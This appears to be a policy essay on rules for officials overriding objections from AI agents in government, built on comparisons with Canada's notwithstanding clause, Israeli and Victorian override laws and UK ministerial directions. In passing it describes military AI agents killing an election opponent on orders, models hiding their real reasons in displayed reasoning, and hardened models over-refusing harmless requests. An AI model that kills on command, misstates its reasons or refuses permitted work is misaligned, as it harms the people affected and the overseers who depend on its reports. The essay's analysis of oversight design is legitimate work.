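But the agent's objection is only a claim about the law. The agent may have misread the statute or missed a regulation, and under the strict rule the minister would have to follow the mistaken objection until a court or the legislature corrected it. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that an agent relying on its own legal reasoning could reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and unsettle the legal order by acting on them.

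A drafter can meet both concerns by looking at what the official claims. The official may believe that the order is lawful and the agent is wrong about the statute, or she may accept that the order is unlawful but want the agent to proceed because the savings matter more. Only a claim that the order is lawful should support an override. Slavkovik and colleagues require users who override a norm to understand that they are breaking it, but a minister who understands that she is breaking the law should lose the power to override.

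This rule need not stop every urgent order. In another of their examples, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. Many legal systems excuse some breaches in an emergency, and an official who relies on such an excuse is still claiming her order is lawful.

Officials will probably learn to make that claim every time, and a minister who wants the savings can usually find a lawyer to call income averaging arguable. Requiring her to state the claim still has some value because it commits her to a reading of the statute that a court can test. But once a court has ruled that the agency must use fortnightly figures, she can no longer treat the question as open, and the agent's objection should stand unless a higher court reverses the ruling or the legislature changes the law.

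### Reserved objections

A reserved objection is one that, under the rules, no official can override on her own authority. A court can still find that the agent was mistaken.

Comparing the harm from the two possible errors helps to identify which objections belong in this category. If carrying out a bad order would do 999 times as much harm as mistakenly halting a good one, an official needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the agent is wrong before overriding it. Few people can judge their own certainty that precisely, especially about an order they gave themselves, so a flat ban on overrides will probably work better than case-by-case judgement. This argument fails when a mistaken halt would also be catastrophic, for example if an agent wrongly refuses to intercept a missile.

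Objections to unlawful killing and serious injury are the clearest candidates for a ban on overrides. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is much more important that AI agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking. A drafter could prohibit overriding an objection that an order would kill or seriously injure someone without legal authority, while allowing overrides in disputes about notice periods and filing dates.

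Threats to elections belong on the list for a different reason. Elected officials get the last word over an AI agent because voters can remove them. If they could use an override to disable elections, they would keep that power without its justification. Section 33 does not apply to democratic rights, so a legislature can't use it to postpone the election at which voters might punish it for an override.

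Ontario ran into this limit when it used section 33 to protect its restrictions on political advertising. The restrictions applied to "third parties", which included unions, campaign groups and individual citizens. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025), a third party could spend up to $24,000 in any one electoral district and $600,000 in total during the year before an election period. Political parties had no limit for the first six months of that year and could spend up to $1 million in the last six. The override blocked the free-expression challenge but did not affect the right to vote. The majority held that the restrictions allowed parties to drown out other voices on political issues for a full year.

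An override should likewise apply only to the grounds for objection that it names. Suppose the agent objects that a mailing uses averaged incomes and misleads debtors about their right to vote. A minister who overrides the objection about averaging has not overridden the one about voting, so the agent should continue to hold the mailing.

The Ontario case also suggests keeping the list narrow. Canadian Lawyer's *Third-party spending limits in Ontario election rules breaches Charter* reports that the province first introduced limits on third-party spending in 2017 to promote equality in political debate. Ontario could therefore claim that it, too, was protecting elections. The first judge to hear the argument about voting rights rejected it, and four of the nine Supreme Court judges would also have ruled for Ontario. An agent that could veto any order affecting political debate would be settling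 questions on which senior judges disagree. A safer list would name particular acts, such as removing eligible voters from the roll, altering results, giving voters false information about how to vote, or using state powers to stop someone from standing for office.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a more extreme threat. In their 2032 scenario, a president losing an election race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A related article in Lawfare cites a similar hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, a case about presidential immunity.

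Suppose the agents had objected and the president could override them. She might publish her decision the next day and let the override expire after a year, but her opponent would already be dead. Accepting liability would also mean little if she were immune from prosecution. Safeguards that depend on voters or courts responding later cannot stop an order that removes the opposition first.

The list of objections that cannot be overridden should also include those that protect the override procedure. If a manager could override the agent's refusal to forge a minister's approval, delete an earlier objection or ignore an expiry date, she could evade all the other rules. Section 33 again offers a precedent, because a legislature cannot use the clause to extend the clause's five-year limit.

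### Who writes the list and who applies it

Critics of reserved objections can fairly reply that whoever drafts the list gains power, because each entry is a subject on which no elected official can overrule a company's product. A vendor that wrote the list could use it to protect its own policies. An outgoing government could reserve objections to cutting its favourite programme, and AI agents would then refuse to make cuts that its successor had promised voters.

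The legislature should enact a short list of objections that can't be overridden, in an ordinary statute that a later legislature can amend. Ministers shouldn't be able to change the list by regulation, since they are among the people it restrains. A determined legislative majority could still delete the entry on elections. A constitution and the courts that enforce it should prevent that.

The agent also gains power because it chooses how to describe its objection. If it presents a dispute about averaging as a threat to voters, the minister loses an override she should have. It might also mistakenly describe a purge of eligible voters as a data quality problem, and a manager could then approve the purge without realising what it was.

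Hernandez Delgado also warns that capable models can omit or reword steps in the reasoning they display, so an agent's stated reason for objecting may not be its real one. Making agents more willing to object does not solve this, because they may also refuse more harmless requests. When Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) strengthened a small model's resistance to harmful requests in *Constitutional Adapters*, its refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points.

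Requiring evidence would expose some of these mistakes. Slavkovik and colleagues want a machine that refuses on safety grounds to provide a safety analysis, and one that refuses because of a norm to cite the norm and the reason it exists. An agent that claims an order threatens voters should likewise have to identify those voters and explain how the order would affect them.

If officials dispute the classification, somebody other than the agent and the person who gave the order should decide it. The question is narrow enough for a judge to answer quickly, and the order can wait until the judge rules. If the judge finds that the objection is not on the list, officials can override it.

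A ruling about one agent may change the behaviour of every copy in government. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against letting a single judge change how all law-following agents interpret the law. They suggest giving such disputes to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country, and note that Congress already sends some election cases to three-judge panels. A random panel would be excessive for an ordinary dispute about debt notices, but it could suit the few objections that no official can override.

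### Specific, blanket and advance overrides

For all other objections, the drafter must decide how much one override can cover. A specific override names one objection. A blanket override covers many orders or objections without naming each, and an advance override comes before the agent has objected or anyone has ruled on the objection. Canadian legislatures may use all three under *Ford* and the 2026 judgment. A rule for AI objections could be stricter, because the form of an override determines what officials and the public learn about an order.

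Suppose the agent halts and reports that 8,700 of the 12,000 debt notices rely on averaged income, citing the provision that counts income by the fortnight. If the rules require a specific override, the minister must identify this objection in her decision to send the notices. She adds that her lawyers think a later regulation permits averaging. Anyone who obtains the record can see what the agent warned about, how many notices were in doubt and why the minister disagreed. A recipient who goes to court can challenge her reading of the regulation directly.

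Now suppose the rules allow blanket overrides. By June the agent has halted 40 batches for various reasons, including the one that relied on averaging and another in which the agency matched 300 people to the wrong employer. The minister signs one document releasing them all. The agent's warnings remain on file, but nobody can tell whether she read them or what she thought of each one. Her lawyers' view of the regulation might answer the objection about averaging, but not the one about the 300 mismatched people. She might also release a batch that threatens voters, if the agent described the problem as something else.

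An advance override can lose even more information. In January the minister approves a year of debt recovery despite any objection the agent may later raise. If the agent keeps checking each batch and recording its objections, officials can read them afterwards. But the agency may turn the checks off to save time, since the notices will go out regardless. The agent then never identifies the 8,700 doubtful notices, and the minister never learns that there was a legal question. An auditor might recover the number later by running the same version of the agent on the old files, if the agency has kept both. A contract term that forbids refusals can have the same effect even if no minister signs an override.

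Saskatchewan's law on pupils' names and pronouns involved a smaller loss of information. Members voted without a final court ruling on whether the rule limited pupils' rights, but a court could still answer that question later with a declaration. According to Mondaq's *Judicial Review Notwithstanding The Charter's "Notwithstanding" Clause?*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that declarations make citizens and legislators aware of such limits. But somebody has to know about a law to challenge it, and debtors have much less chance of challenging a calculation that they don't know about and that the agent never checked.

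Officials still have good reason to want broader overrides. If the agent raises the same averaging objection every week, a minister who must sign 52 identical decisions a year will soon stop reading them. A drafter can avoid this by letting one override cover repeated objections that rest on the same legal provision, method of calculation and facts. The mistake about employers would need a new decision, and so would a large increase in scale, because a minister who approved 12,000 notices has not necessarily approved 200,000. Officials would also need to check a sample of the supposed repeats, in case the agent has grouped different problems together.

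Advance overrides are harder to justify because the official doesn't yet know what objection she is overriding. They make sense only where a halt could cause serious harm before anyone could respond, as with a system that intercepts missiles. The debt notices, by contrast, can wait a few days while the minister reads the objection. Even when an advance override is justified, the agent should continue its checks and record the objections it would have raised, so that officials can examine them once the danger has passed.

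## Reserving the override for the legislature

The strictest rule on who may override would stop the minister, as well as the manager, from releasing the debt notices. Parliament would have to vote on the agent's objection. Section 33 reserves the Canadian override for legislatures in this way, and the argument for treating AI objections the same way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An override changes what the state may do.
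2. Such a change needs the consent of elected representatives.
3. Open debate with an opposition present exposes abuse.
4. Therefore only the legislature should override.

The argument deals only with wrongful overrides. But a mistaken objection stays in force if the legislature never reviews it, so the conclusion also depends on how much time the legislature has to review objections.

### What an override changes

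The claim that an override changes what the state may do applies better to section 33 than to an AI objection, since a minister who overrides the benefits agent does not change the statute. But in practice her decision determines how the agency will treat thousands of people, and every office that runs the same agent will probably follow it. Choosing between two ways of calculating income is close to making law, whoever does it, while releasing a batch after someone has checked where 300 people worked affects only that batch. The claim is therefore reasonable for disputes about a general rule or method but wrong for disputes about the facts in a file.

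A legislature can also make an unlawful act lawful, which no minister can do. The Australian state of Victoria needed this in 2026. Its justice department had created a new job title for some of the officers who supervise offenders in the community, but had not updated the paperwork that gave them their powers. According to the debate in the Parliament of Victoria's *Corrections Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), two years of their decisions might have been invalid on a technicality, so the government asked Parliament to validate them retrospectively. An AI agent that checked each officer's authority could have halted the same work, perhaps correctly. A minister could have overridden the agent, but the override would not have supplied the missing legal authority.

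### Consent, and Israel's meat law

Elected representatives pass statutes that give ministers powers, and ministers use those powers every day without needing separate consent for each act. A statute could also let ministers override certain kinds of objection, and the voters' representatives would then have consented to those overrides. The need for consent is therefore a good reason for the legislature to write the override rules, but a weaker reason for it to decide each case.

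A defender of the legislature can reply that ministers often want to use a power for purposes it was never meant to serve. In Israel, for example, the government had imported all the country's frozen meat since the founding of the state, and in 1992 it decided to leave the trade to private firms. It then hesitated because those firms might import non-kosher meat. According to the Supreme Court of Israel's *Meatrael v. The Knesset of Israel* (1997), ministers wanted to avoid offending religious citizens and to keep a promise to a coalition partner. Meatrael, an importer, sued. The Court held that these aims were irrelevant to the power to grant import licences and ordered the government to issue them. Ministers who still wanted imports to be kosher could ask the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to pass a law requiring it.

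One of the judges had remarked that a kosher-only law would breach the Basic Law on freedom of occupation, which protects the right to pursue any trade. (Basic Laws serve as Israel's constitution.) The Knesset responded by adding an override clause modelled on section 33. Under section 8 of the Knesset's *Basic-Law* (1994) on freedom of occupation, a law that restricts this freedom more than the Basic Law normally allows is still valid if a majority of all Knesset members pass it (at least 61 of the 120, however few attend) and it states expressly that it applies despite the Basic Law. Such a law expires after four years at most. The clause took effect on 10 March 1994, and the Knesset used it for the meat law about two weeks later.

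Meatrael and other importers challenged the law, and in November 1996 the judges unanimously rejected their petition. President Aharon Barak held that the Knesset could use the clause to restrict freedom of occupation but not to abolish it. The importers also argued that the law infringed their rights to property and equality and the public's freedom of conscience, which they based on a different Basic Law that has no override clause. Barak held that an override could cover harm to these other rights only if the harm followed naturally from the restriction on trade, was secondary to it, and was not serious in itself. He assumed for the sake of argument that the law infringed these rights, and found that the harm met all three conditions.

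Barak's test could help with objections that have several grounds. Suppose the legislature overrides the objection about averaged income, and the agent then objects that the higher debts will push some people over the threshold for late-payment fees. If the fees are small, this harm follows from the decision the legislature has already made, and a second vote would achieve little. A false statement about voting rights in the same letter would fail the test because it is unrelated to averaging.

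The meat law appears to be the only statute for which the Knesset has used section 8, but this is weak evidence that the procedure restrained anyone. The clause covers a single right, so there are few occasions to use it, and the government that wanted the meat law obtained the clause first. In 1996 the Supreme Court of Israel still expected the meat law to lapse after four years, but section 8 now exempts from expiry any law that the Knesset adopted in the Basic Law's first year, which by the judgment's dates includes the meat law. The Knesset can amend this Basic Law with the same majority that it needs for an override, a majority of its members.

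### Victoria's override

Victoria's legislature has a broader power and has used it more often. The state's Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities is an ordinary statute passed in 2006, and judges cannot strike down other statutes for breaching it. They must interpret a law in a way that respects rights if the law's purpose allows. If it doesn't, the higher courts can issue a declaration of inconsistency. The declaration has no legal force, but the minister must answer it in writing within six months.

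Section 31 lets Parliament switch off both of these powers for a particular law. Debeljak (2022), in *Of Parole and Public Emergencies*, sets out the procedure. Parliament declares in an Act that a provision has effect despite the Charter, and the declaration can override any Charter right. The member who introduces the Bill must explain to Parliament what exceptional circumstances justify the override. The official notes to the Charter give threats to national security and states of emergency as examples of such circumstances. The Act is still valid if the member gives no explanation. The declaration expires after five years, but Parliament may renew it.

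By July 2026 Parliament had made four such declarations in 20 years, none dealing with an emergency, as the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Corrections Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) points out. One accompanied a scheme to regulate lawyers uniformly across Australian states, most of which have no rights charter. The other three dealt with parole. In 2014 Parliament passed a law about one man, Julian Knight, a month before he finished his minimum term. It allowed the parole board to release him only if he was close to death or seriously incapacitated, and no longer a danger. AUSPUBLAW's *Knight’s Watch* (2017) quotes the minister's promise that Victorians would be "protected forever" from the possibility of his release. A declaration that expired after five years could not keep that promise, so the Parliament of Victoria's *Corrections Amendment (Parole) Act 2014* (2014)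 excludes the expiry rule along with the rest of the Charter.

Parliament did the same to another prisoner, Craig Minogue, in 2018. In 2023 the police minister told Parliament that a new clause for a third named prisoner mirrored the restrictions on the other two (Parliament of Victoria, 2023). Liberty Victoria, a civil liberties group, complained that the government had included an override in one of the parole laws without explaining why it was necessary. Yet when the pandemic, a clear emergency, arrived in 2020, Parliament passed its main emergency law without using section 31.

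Victoria's Parliament has made four overrides in 20 years. This is little evidence of restraint, because Parliament seldom needs an override when its laws stay in force whatever the courts think of them. Debeljak gives two examples in which Parliament reversed a court's rights-friendly interpretation by passing an ordinary statute. A government review in 2015 recommended repealing section 31, partly because it did not deter limits on rights. The parole cases support that conclusion and show that a legislature that can override its own charter by ordinary statute can also drop the conditions on overriding whenever they get in the way. If the rules for overriding AI objections are in an ordinary statute, they will bind ministers much more firmly than they bind the legislature.

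The parole laws raise another problem with sending every AI objection to a vote. Members would sometimes have to decide about one identifiable person. If the benefits agent objected to a single debt notice, members would discuss the recipient's income in public, and some would be thinking about the next day's headlines. A court or tribunal is a better place for such a case.

### When the opposition agrees with the government

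In a parliamentary system, the cabinet usually controls a majority held together by party discipline, so a vote on an override may only repeat a decision the minister has already made. In Israel, the pressure for the meat law came partly from a bargain between parties in the government. The case for open debate therefore depends heavily on the opposition, which can embarrass the government by exposing an abuse but has little reason to do so when the victims are unpopular with its own voters.

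Another Victorian law passed in 2026 is a good test. Prisoners in the state had a right to at least an hour a day in the open air, weather permitting. Early that year a judge found that many of the yards in high-security units did not provide it. The government appealed and introduced a Bill to let prison managers withhold the hour for operational reasons, sometimes for long periods. The new rule would apply in all the state's prisons, which held 7,494 adults at the end of May. The Bill included a section 31 override with no expiry date. The minister conceded that the Bill could limit the rights to humane treatment and to protection from cruel treatment, and that he could not justify the longer restrictions under the Charter.

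Victorian Legislation's *Corrections Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), the Bill's official timeline, records that the government introduced the Bill on 17 June and moved its second reading the next day. Debate resumed on 30 July, and the lower house had to finish it by 5 pm that day. The government had widened the Bill the day before to include the unrelated paperwork error, so members had to deal with both subjects.

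When the Parliament of Victoria debated the Bill, the lead opposition speaker said at the start that his party would not oppose it. He talked mostly about staff shortages, the closure of a private prison and prisoners' access to a weight-loss drug, and mentioned the permanent exemption from the Charter only in passing. The house passed the Bill that day. Sadler reports in *Victoria Passes Prison Open Air Restrictions Despite Human Rights Concerns* that it became law with the support of both main parties, against the votes of the Greens and some crossbenchers (members outside the main parties).

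The opposition may have sincerely agreed. The government made serious points when it argued that shared yards are unsafe for some high-risk prisoners and that rebuilding is not always feasible. The parliamentary process also did some good. It put the minister's concession on the record and gave the rights commission three weeks to object in writing, and the final law requires a review within three years. A minister acting alone could have avoided all of this. Still, the override passed easily even though the debate exposed a limit on rights that the government itself could not fully justify.

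People who owe money to a benefits agency could be in a similar position. If both main parties have promised to be tough on overpayments, neither gains much by asking why the agent stopped the notices. Free votes would help in some cases, as with the New Brunswick vaccination bill, but party leaders usually decide when to allow one.

Even when party discipline guarantees that a government will win the vote, debating an override takes time away from its other bills. This gives it a reason to drop overrides it doesn't care much about. That reason largely disappears if ministers can put 50 overrides in one bill, as Quebec did on a much larger scale in 1982.

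### Secret and urgent orders

Some orders can't be debated in the open. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI agent that searches a suspect's messages, and the agent objects that the warrant does not cover messages to his lawyer. A public vote on overriding the objection would warn the suspect. A small committee of legislators with security clearance, including some from the opposition, could vote in private instead. They could question the agency's director and vote no, but they could not tell voters what they had learned, so voters could hardly punish an abuse. The committee would still be a better check than a minister alone. In this example, though, the agency should ask a judge for a wider warrant, since the dispute is about what the existing one allows.

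Exempting secret work entirely from the legislature-only rule would remove the check where outsiders are least likely to discover a wrongful override. A closed legislative committee would still involve at least a few people who don't owe their jobs to the minister.

Delay causes problems for many more orders than secrecy does. Victoria's lower house took 43 days to pass the open-air Bill, and Israel's meat law took more than three months from the first bill, including the time spent changing the Basic Law. Saskatchewan needed 22 days for its pronoun law. In each case the government badly wanted the measure. A legislature may also be in recess or dissolved for an election when an objection arises.

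The debt notices could wait 43 days. The agency would still collect the money later, and if the agent turned out to be right, the delay would have saved thousands of people from a false demand. But an agent might also refuse to open a reservoir's floodgates because there may be campers downstream, when the police cleared the campsite an hour earlier. The engineer would need an answer within minutes, and no legislature can act that fast. One solution is a provisional override, which lets a minister act at once but lapses unless the legislature confirms it by a deadline.

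### Two hundred objections a year

The greatest practical difficulty is the number of objections. All the figures here are invented, but they give a sense of scale. Suppose a government makes 10 million decisions a year with the help of AI agents, and the agents object once in every 50,000:

10,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 200 objections a year.

If the chamber sits for 120 days a year, 200 objections come to about 1.7 per sitting day. At 90 minutes for each debate and vote, they would take 300 hours, or 37.5 eight-hour sittings, nearly a third of the year's total. Officials would withdraw some orders and answer some objections without needing an override, but even if only half of the objections reached the chamber, it would face almost one every sitting day.

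The objection rate matters most in this calculation, and the legislature does not control it. A supplier's training choices could raise the rate enough to fill a parliament's timetable. If a new version of the agent objected once in every 5,000 decisions, the chamber would face 2,000 objections a year, or about 17 per sitting day. Members would respond as overworked people usually do, by approving overrides in bulk without reading them. Reserving the override for the legislature would then produce the blanket overrides that a drafter should want to avoid.

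Three remedies could reduce the load. The table applies them in turn to the original 200 objections, again with invented numbers.

| Stage | Matters left for the full chamber |
|---|---|
| All objections | 200 |
| After a separate check settles 120 factual disputes | 80 |
| After the remaining objections are grouped into classes | 16 |
| After a committee decides 12 of the classes | 4 |

Filtering out factual disputes is the easiest of the three to justify. Members of parliament have no special ability to find out where 300 people worked, so someone other than the official who gave the order should check the records. But officials might pass off a legal question as a factual one to keep it from parliament. The manager might claim, for example, that averaging only estimates what a person earned in a given fortnight, which is a matter of fact. A dispute should stop being treated as factual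 as soon as the agent cites a legal provision and checking the records can't resolve the objection.

If members vote on classes of objection, they decide once whether the agency may use averaged income, and their decision covers every batch that raises the same point. This also suits a legislature best, since it normally makes general rules. Each class should cover only true repeats, as with a minister's override of a recurring objection. Sixteen votes would take 24 hours, or three sitting days, and members would have some chance of understanding each one. If a class of objection depends on what the benefits statute means, members may do better to amend the statute.

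Delegating to a committee saves the full chamber the most time but attracts less public attention, and the government will usually have a majority on the committee too. In Victoria, a parliamentary committee must check every bill against the Charter, but Debeljak notes that members may pass a bill before the committee has reported. An override should therefore not take effect until the override committee has reported on it. A small number of members, perhaps five, should also be able to send any case to the full chamber, so that a government majority on the committee can't quietly dispose of an awkward one.

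A drafter can use the same approach to decide which matters belong to the legislature. The averaging dispute does, because it affects thousands of people, depends on a statute the legislature wrote, and can wait six weeks. Action on the mismatched employers or the floodgates should never have to wait for a vote.

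## Letting ministers and agency heads override

A minister can act much sooner than a parliament. If the rules let her override the benefits agent, she could read its objection and release the 12,000 debt notices the same day. In *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, the UK Government argues for faster decisions generally. It complains that consultation has become "an industry of dither and delay" and wants ministers to decide and act by default.

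The minister also has better advice than most legislators, because her department runs the benefits system every day and employs lawyers who know the regulations. But some of those advisers probably designed the averaging method, and a minister who signs an override without reading their briefing adds no expertise.

The best argument for executive override is that everyone would know whom to blame. A minister who signs an override can't shift the blame to colleagues, as members of a parliament can when they approve one by vote. A writer in Civil Service World, a magazine for British officials, adds that only a minister has the democratic mandate to take risks with public money.

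But this person usually wants the order carried out. In the earlier example, wrongful notices would do nine times as much harm as a mistaken halt, so the minister should override only if the agent has less than a 10 per cent chance of being right. If her lawyers put that chance at 30 per cent, she should hold the notices. But suppose she has promised the savings in the budget and missing the target would embarrass her. If she counts the embarrassment as four units of loss, on top of the one unit that the public would bear from a mistaken halt, her threshold rises to 5 / (9 + 5), or about 36 per cent, and she sends the notices. She gets the decision wrong because she has counted her own loss as well as the public's, even though she has read the statute correctly and been honest about the odds.

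The agency head made no promise in the budget, so he may judge more impartially. But he probably needs the minister's goodwill, he may have approved the averaging himself, and nobody elected him. He is better placed to settle disputes about files and equipment than about what the statute means.

### How a British minister overrules an accounting officer

British ministers already overrule formal objections from their officials through a procedure called a ministerial direction. Each public body has an accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the money it spends. In a government department, the accounting officer is the permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant.

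Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the accounting officer must test significant proposals against four standards. Regularity means that the spending has a legal basis and the approval of Parliament and the Treasury. Propriety means that it meets high standards of public conduct. Value for money involves a comparison with the alternatives, including doing nothing. Feasibility means that the department can deliver the proposal accurately and on time. If a proposal fails any of these, the procedure runs as follows:

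1. The accounting officer tells the minister which standard the proposal fails.
2. They look for a way to change the proposal so that it passes.
3. If they find none and the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer asks for a written direction. It is good practice to talk to the Treasury before doing so.
4. The minister issues the direction. If she gives it orally, written confirmation must follow promptly.
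5. The accounting officer carries it out "without further ado" and sends the papers to two parliamentary committees, the head of the National Audit Office and a Treasury official. The department publishes both letters unless the public interest requires secrecy.
6. The accounting officer keeps trying to bring the policy up to standard, and returns to the minister if circumstances change significantly.

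At the fourth step, responsibility for the decision passes to the minister, though the accounting officer still implements it, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Its former chief executive Peter Riddell told Civil Service World that a direction usually follows a long and vigorous argument, and that the permanent secretary wants it as protection when a committee asks questions later.

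An override of an AI objection could copy nearly all of this. But no committee can call the agent to account, so it has no responsibility to hand over. Responsibility would instead move from the manager who gave the order to the minister who insisted on it. That is fair to the manager, but it also gives her a motive to refer every awkward objection to the minister. The Northern Ireland Audit Office noted a similar ambiguity in requests for directions, which can show that an official is strong enough to uphold the rules or that the official wants to pass on the blame.

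Permanent secretaries may also ask for too few directions. PoliticsHome's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* summarises a report which found that they were not using the power effectively to protect value for money. According to the report, the threat of a public request can stop a bad decision before anyone has to make the request. This works only if the threat is credible, and an official who has to keep working with the same minister has reasons to keep quiet. Managers might take the prospect of an AI agent's objection more seriously because the agent has no career to protect, although its supplier may want it to object less in order to get a contract renewed.

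The procedure is least clear when the objection is that spending would be illegal. In Northern Ireland, the Department of Finance's *Guidance on Ministerial Directions* (2026) lists a proposal "outside the legal powers" among the concerns that an official should raise through this procedure. HM Treasury warns, however, that a direction does not permit unlawful action or protect it from a court. An accounting officer who is unsure whether a payment is legal can follow a direction and still accept that limit. One who is certain that the payment is illegal has to follow the direction "without further ado", even though the direction cannot make the payment lawful. AI override rules can avoid this conflict by letting a minister override an objection of illegality only if she claims that her order is lawful.

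### Two directions, each issued the same day

On 12 April 2025 the British government was preparing to take control of the British Steel site at Scunthorpe, where the blast furnaces had to keep running because a furnace that cools may never restart. In *British Steel*, Gareth Davies, permanent secretary at the Department for Business and Trade, told the minister that he agreed with the plan but lacked the evidence to confirm that it was feasible or good value. He did not know what the current owners would do before the government took over, whether raw materials would arrive, or what the site would cost to run. He stressed that he was not calling the plan poor value. Reynolds (2025), in *Maintaining Operation of British Steel's Blast Furnaces*, issued a direction to proceed the same day, noting that both men thought the action was in the public interest.

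An AI agent could halt for the same reason, because it ran out of time to check an order rather than because it found something wrong. Officials will override that kind of halt more readily, and usually they should. But the agent should label it clearly, because if the form doesn't distinguish "I could not finish checking" from "8,700 of these debts are wrong", ministers will learn to treat the second as casually as the first.

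The other direction, which concerned a severance payment, is less reassuring. In February 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Catherine Little, permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, that the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Chris Wormald, would be stepping down, and asked her to approve the discretionary parts of his severance package. Little (2026), in *Letter from Cat Little CB*, replied that the payment was regular and feasible, but she asked for a direction on two grounds. The Cabinet Secretary manages permanent secretaries, so if one of them approved his payment, there would at least appear to be a conflict of interest. The award was also larger than his contract required, and she had too little information to judge whether it was good value.

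In her letter, she also gave the Prime Minister a justification, writing that he could consider the public interest in concluding the matter and in sparing the government a distraction. Starmer (2026) replied the same day in *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*. He repeated both considerations, said he was satisfied and directed her to proceed.

By precedent, the Prime Minister was the right person to decide, and Little's own conflict of interest left her few alternatives. But he wanted the payment and was ruling on an objection to it. His letter was only a few sentences long, and the objector had drafted the reasons in it. A benefits minister could also rely on reasons drafted for her if the agent's objection included a list of considerations in favour of overriding it. It would be better for the agent to give only the facts and its grounds for objecting, and for the minister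 to find her own reasons for overriding it.

HM Treasury partly addresses self-interest by allowing another minister in the department to issue the direction if the senior minister has a conflict of interest. That helps if she owns shares in the debt collection company. It helps much less if her interest is the ordinary political one of having promised savings, because her junior colleague has probably defended the same promise. A minister from another department would be more independent, but he would know less about benefits and might expect a favour in return.

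### How often ministers use the power

The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted directions across the United Kingdom from April 1998 to October 2022.

| Government | April 1998 to January 2020 | January 2020 to October 2022 | Of the later ones, due to the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster | 56 | 26 | 15 |
| Northern Ireland | 36 | 69 | 51 |
| Scotland | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wales | 1 | 0 | 0 |

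Ministerial directions at Westminster rose from two or three a year to about nine. In *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, Durrant thought the record number in 2020 understandable in a crisis but warned the government against getting used to it. The figures partly support his warning. Without the pandemic directions, Westminster's later rate was still about four a year, and Northern Ireland's was about six, compared with two or three in earlier years when its Assembly was sitting.

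Northern Ireland has an extra safeguard. After a minister issues a direction there, the permanent secretary must get approval from the finance minister, or from the whole Executive (the power-sharing cabinet) if the matter affects other departments. Ministers there still issued more directions than Westminster ministers did, for a much smaller government, although the extra step might be expected to discourage them. Perhaps a minister feels freer to direct when a colleague will share the responsibility. The Audit Office did not know the cause and recommended that officials find out. A high count does not prove abuse. The Assembly's Public Accounts Committee had found no inappropriately issued direction, although it had yet to examine the latest 14 at the time of the count.

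Officials also began to use directions for new purposes. Eight of those 14 cited "affordability", which Northern Ireland's rules did not list as a ground. At the time there was no Executive and no agreed budget, and permanent secretaries needed somebody to take responsibility for spending money they might not have. Similarly, according to Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions*, two senior officials in Westminster told department heads to seek directions for Brexit spending whenever they were unsure whether they had legislative approval. HM Treasury now limits this practice. Under *Spending in a Crisis* (2026), a department should use a direction only if it cannot redesign the policy to meet the standards, and never to get round the government's collective decisions.

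An agency could easily fall into the same habit. If nobody has updated the regulation on income averaging, a standing instruction to "get an override" takes less work than writing a new regulation, and after a year or two the override is a routine part of issuing debts.

Britain's public record doesn't settle whether publicity reduces the number of directions. Since 2011 the British government's default has been to publish them, and its official collection, *Ministerial Directions*, contains none from 2011 to 2014. Ministers may have held back to avoid attention. They may also have issued some in secret, and outsiders can't check, since the Treasury minister James Murray confirmed in *Ministerial Powers* (2026) that the government does not publish information about confidential directions. Any public record of AI overrides would need to at least count the secret ones.

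### Ministers' overrides in court

In *R (on the application of Evans) and another* (2015), the UK Supreme Court refused to restore a minister's veto even though a statute expressly provided for one. Rob Evans, a journalist at The Guardian, had asked government departments for letters that Prince Charles wrote to them. The departments refused, and the Information Commissioner agreed with them. Evans appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which ordered disclosure. The departments did not appeal. Instead, on 16 October 2012, the Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, used section 53 of the Freedom of Information Act to cancel the order.

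Section 53 required him to certify that he had "reasonable grounds" for believing that the departments had not broken the Act. He argued that the letters contained strong opinions and that publishing them could make people doubt the future king's political neutrality, as Public Law for Everyone's *Of Black Spiders and Constitutional Bedrock* (2015) recounts. The High Court accepted his reasons, calling them "cogent and not irrational", according to UKSC Blog's *Case Preview*. The Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed the certificate, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to two.

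The case summary *Evans and Another, Regina (on The Application of) v Attorney General* gives the central holding that the Attorney General could not override a tribunal solely because he disagreed with it. Doing so would have breached the principles that a court's decision binds the parties and that courts review what ministers do, not the other way round. The majority was less united than the vote suggests, as Panopticon's *Why Evans gets the spiders* (2015) attributes the leading view to only three of the five judges in the majority.

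Critics think that the Court rewrote the Act. Policy Exchange's *Judging the Public Interest* (2015) argues that section 53 clearly authorised Grieve's decision, and it is hard to see what the veto was for if a minister could not use it when he disagreed. Lord Wilson, who dissented, pointed out that only a cabinet minister or the Attorney General could sign a certificate, by convention after consulting the cabinet, and that both Houses of Parliament received a copy. Those safeguards are better than most drafters would think to include, but the Court still ruled against Grieve's use of the veto.

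A minister who overrides an AI objection would be in a stronger legal position than Grieve was, because an agent's reading of a statute, unlike a court's, binds nobody. She would lose that advantage once a judge or tribunal agreed with the agent. This tempts her to sign the override before anyone can get a ruling, which is another reason to let courts judge the objection afterwards. The rules should also state explicitly whether disagreeing with the agent is a sufficient reason for an override, because the Freedom of Information Act left judges to decide that.

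In Canada, a clause making the minister's decision final would fail. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously decided *Democracy Watch v Canada (Attorney General)* on 30 July 2026. The dispute began when the federal ethics commissioner cleared former Prime Minister Justin Trudeau over two funding decisions involving the WE Charity. Democracy Watch, a campaign group, asked the courts to review the commissioner's report for errors of fact and law. The Conflict of Interest Act made the report final and allowed review only on a few other grounds.

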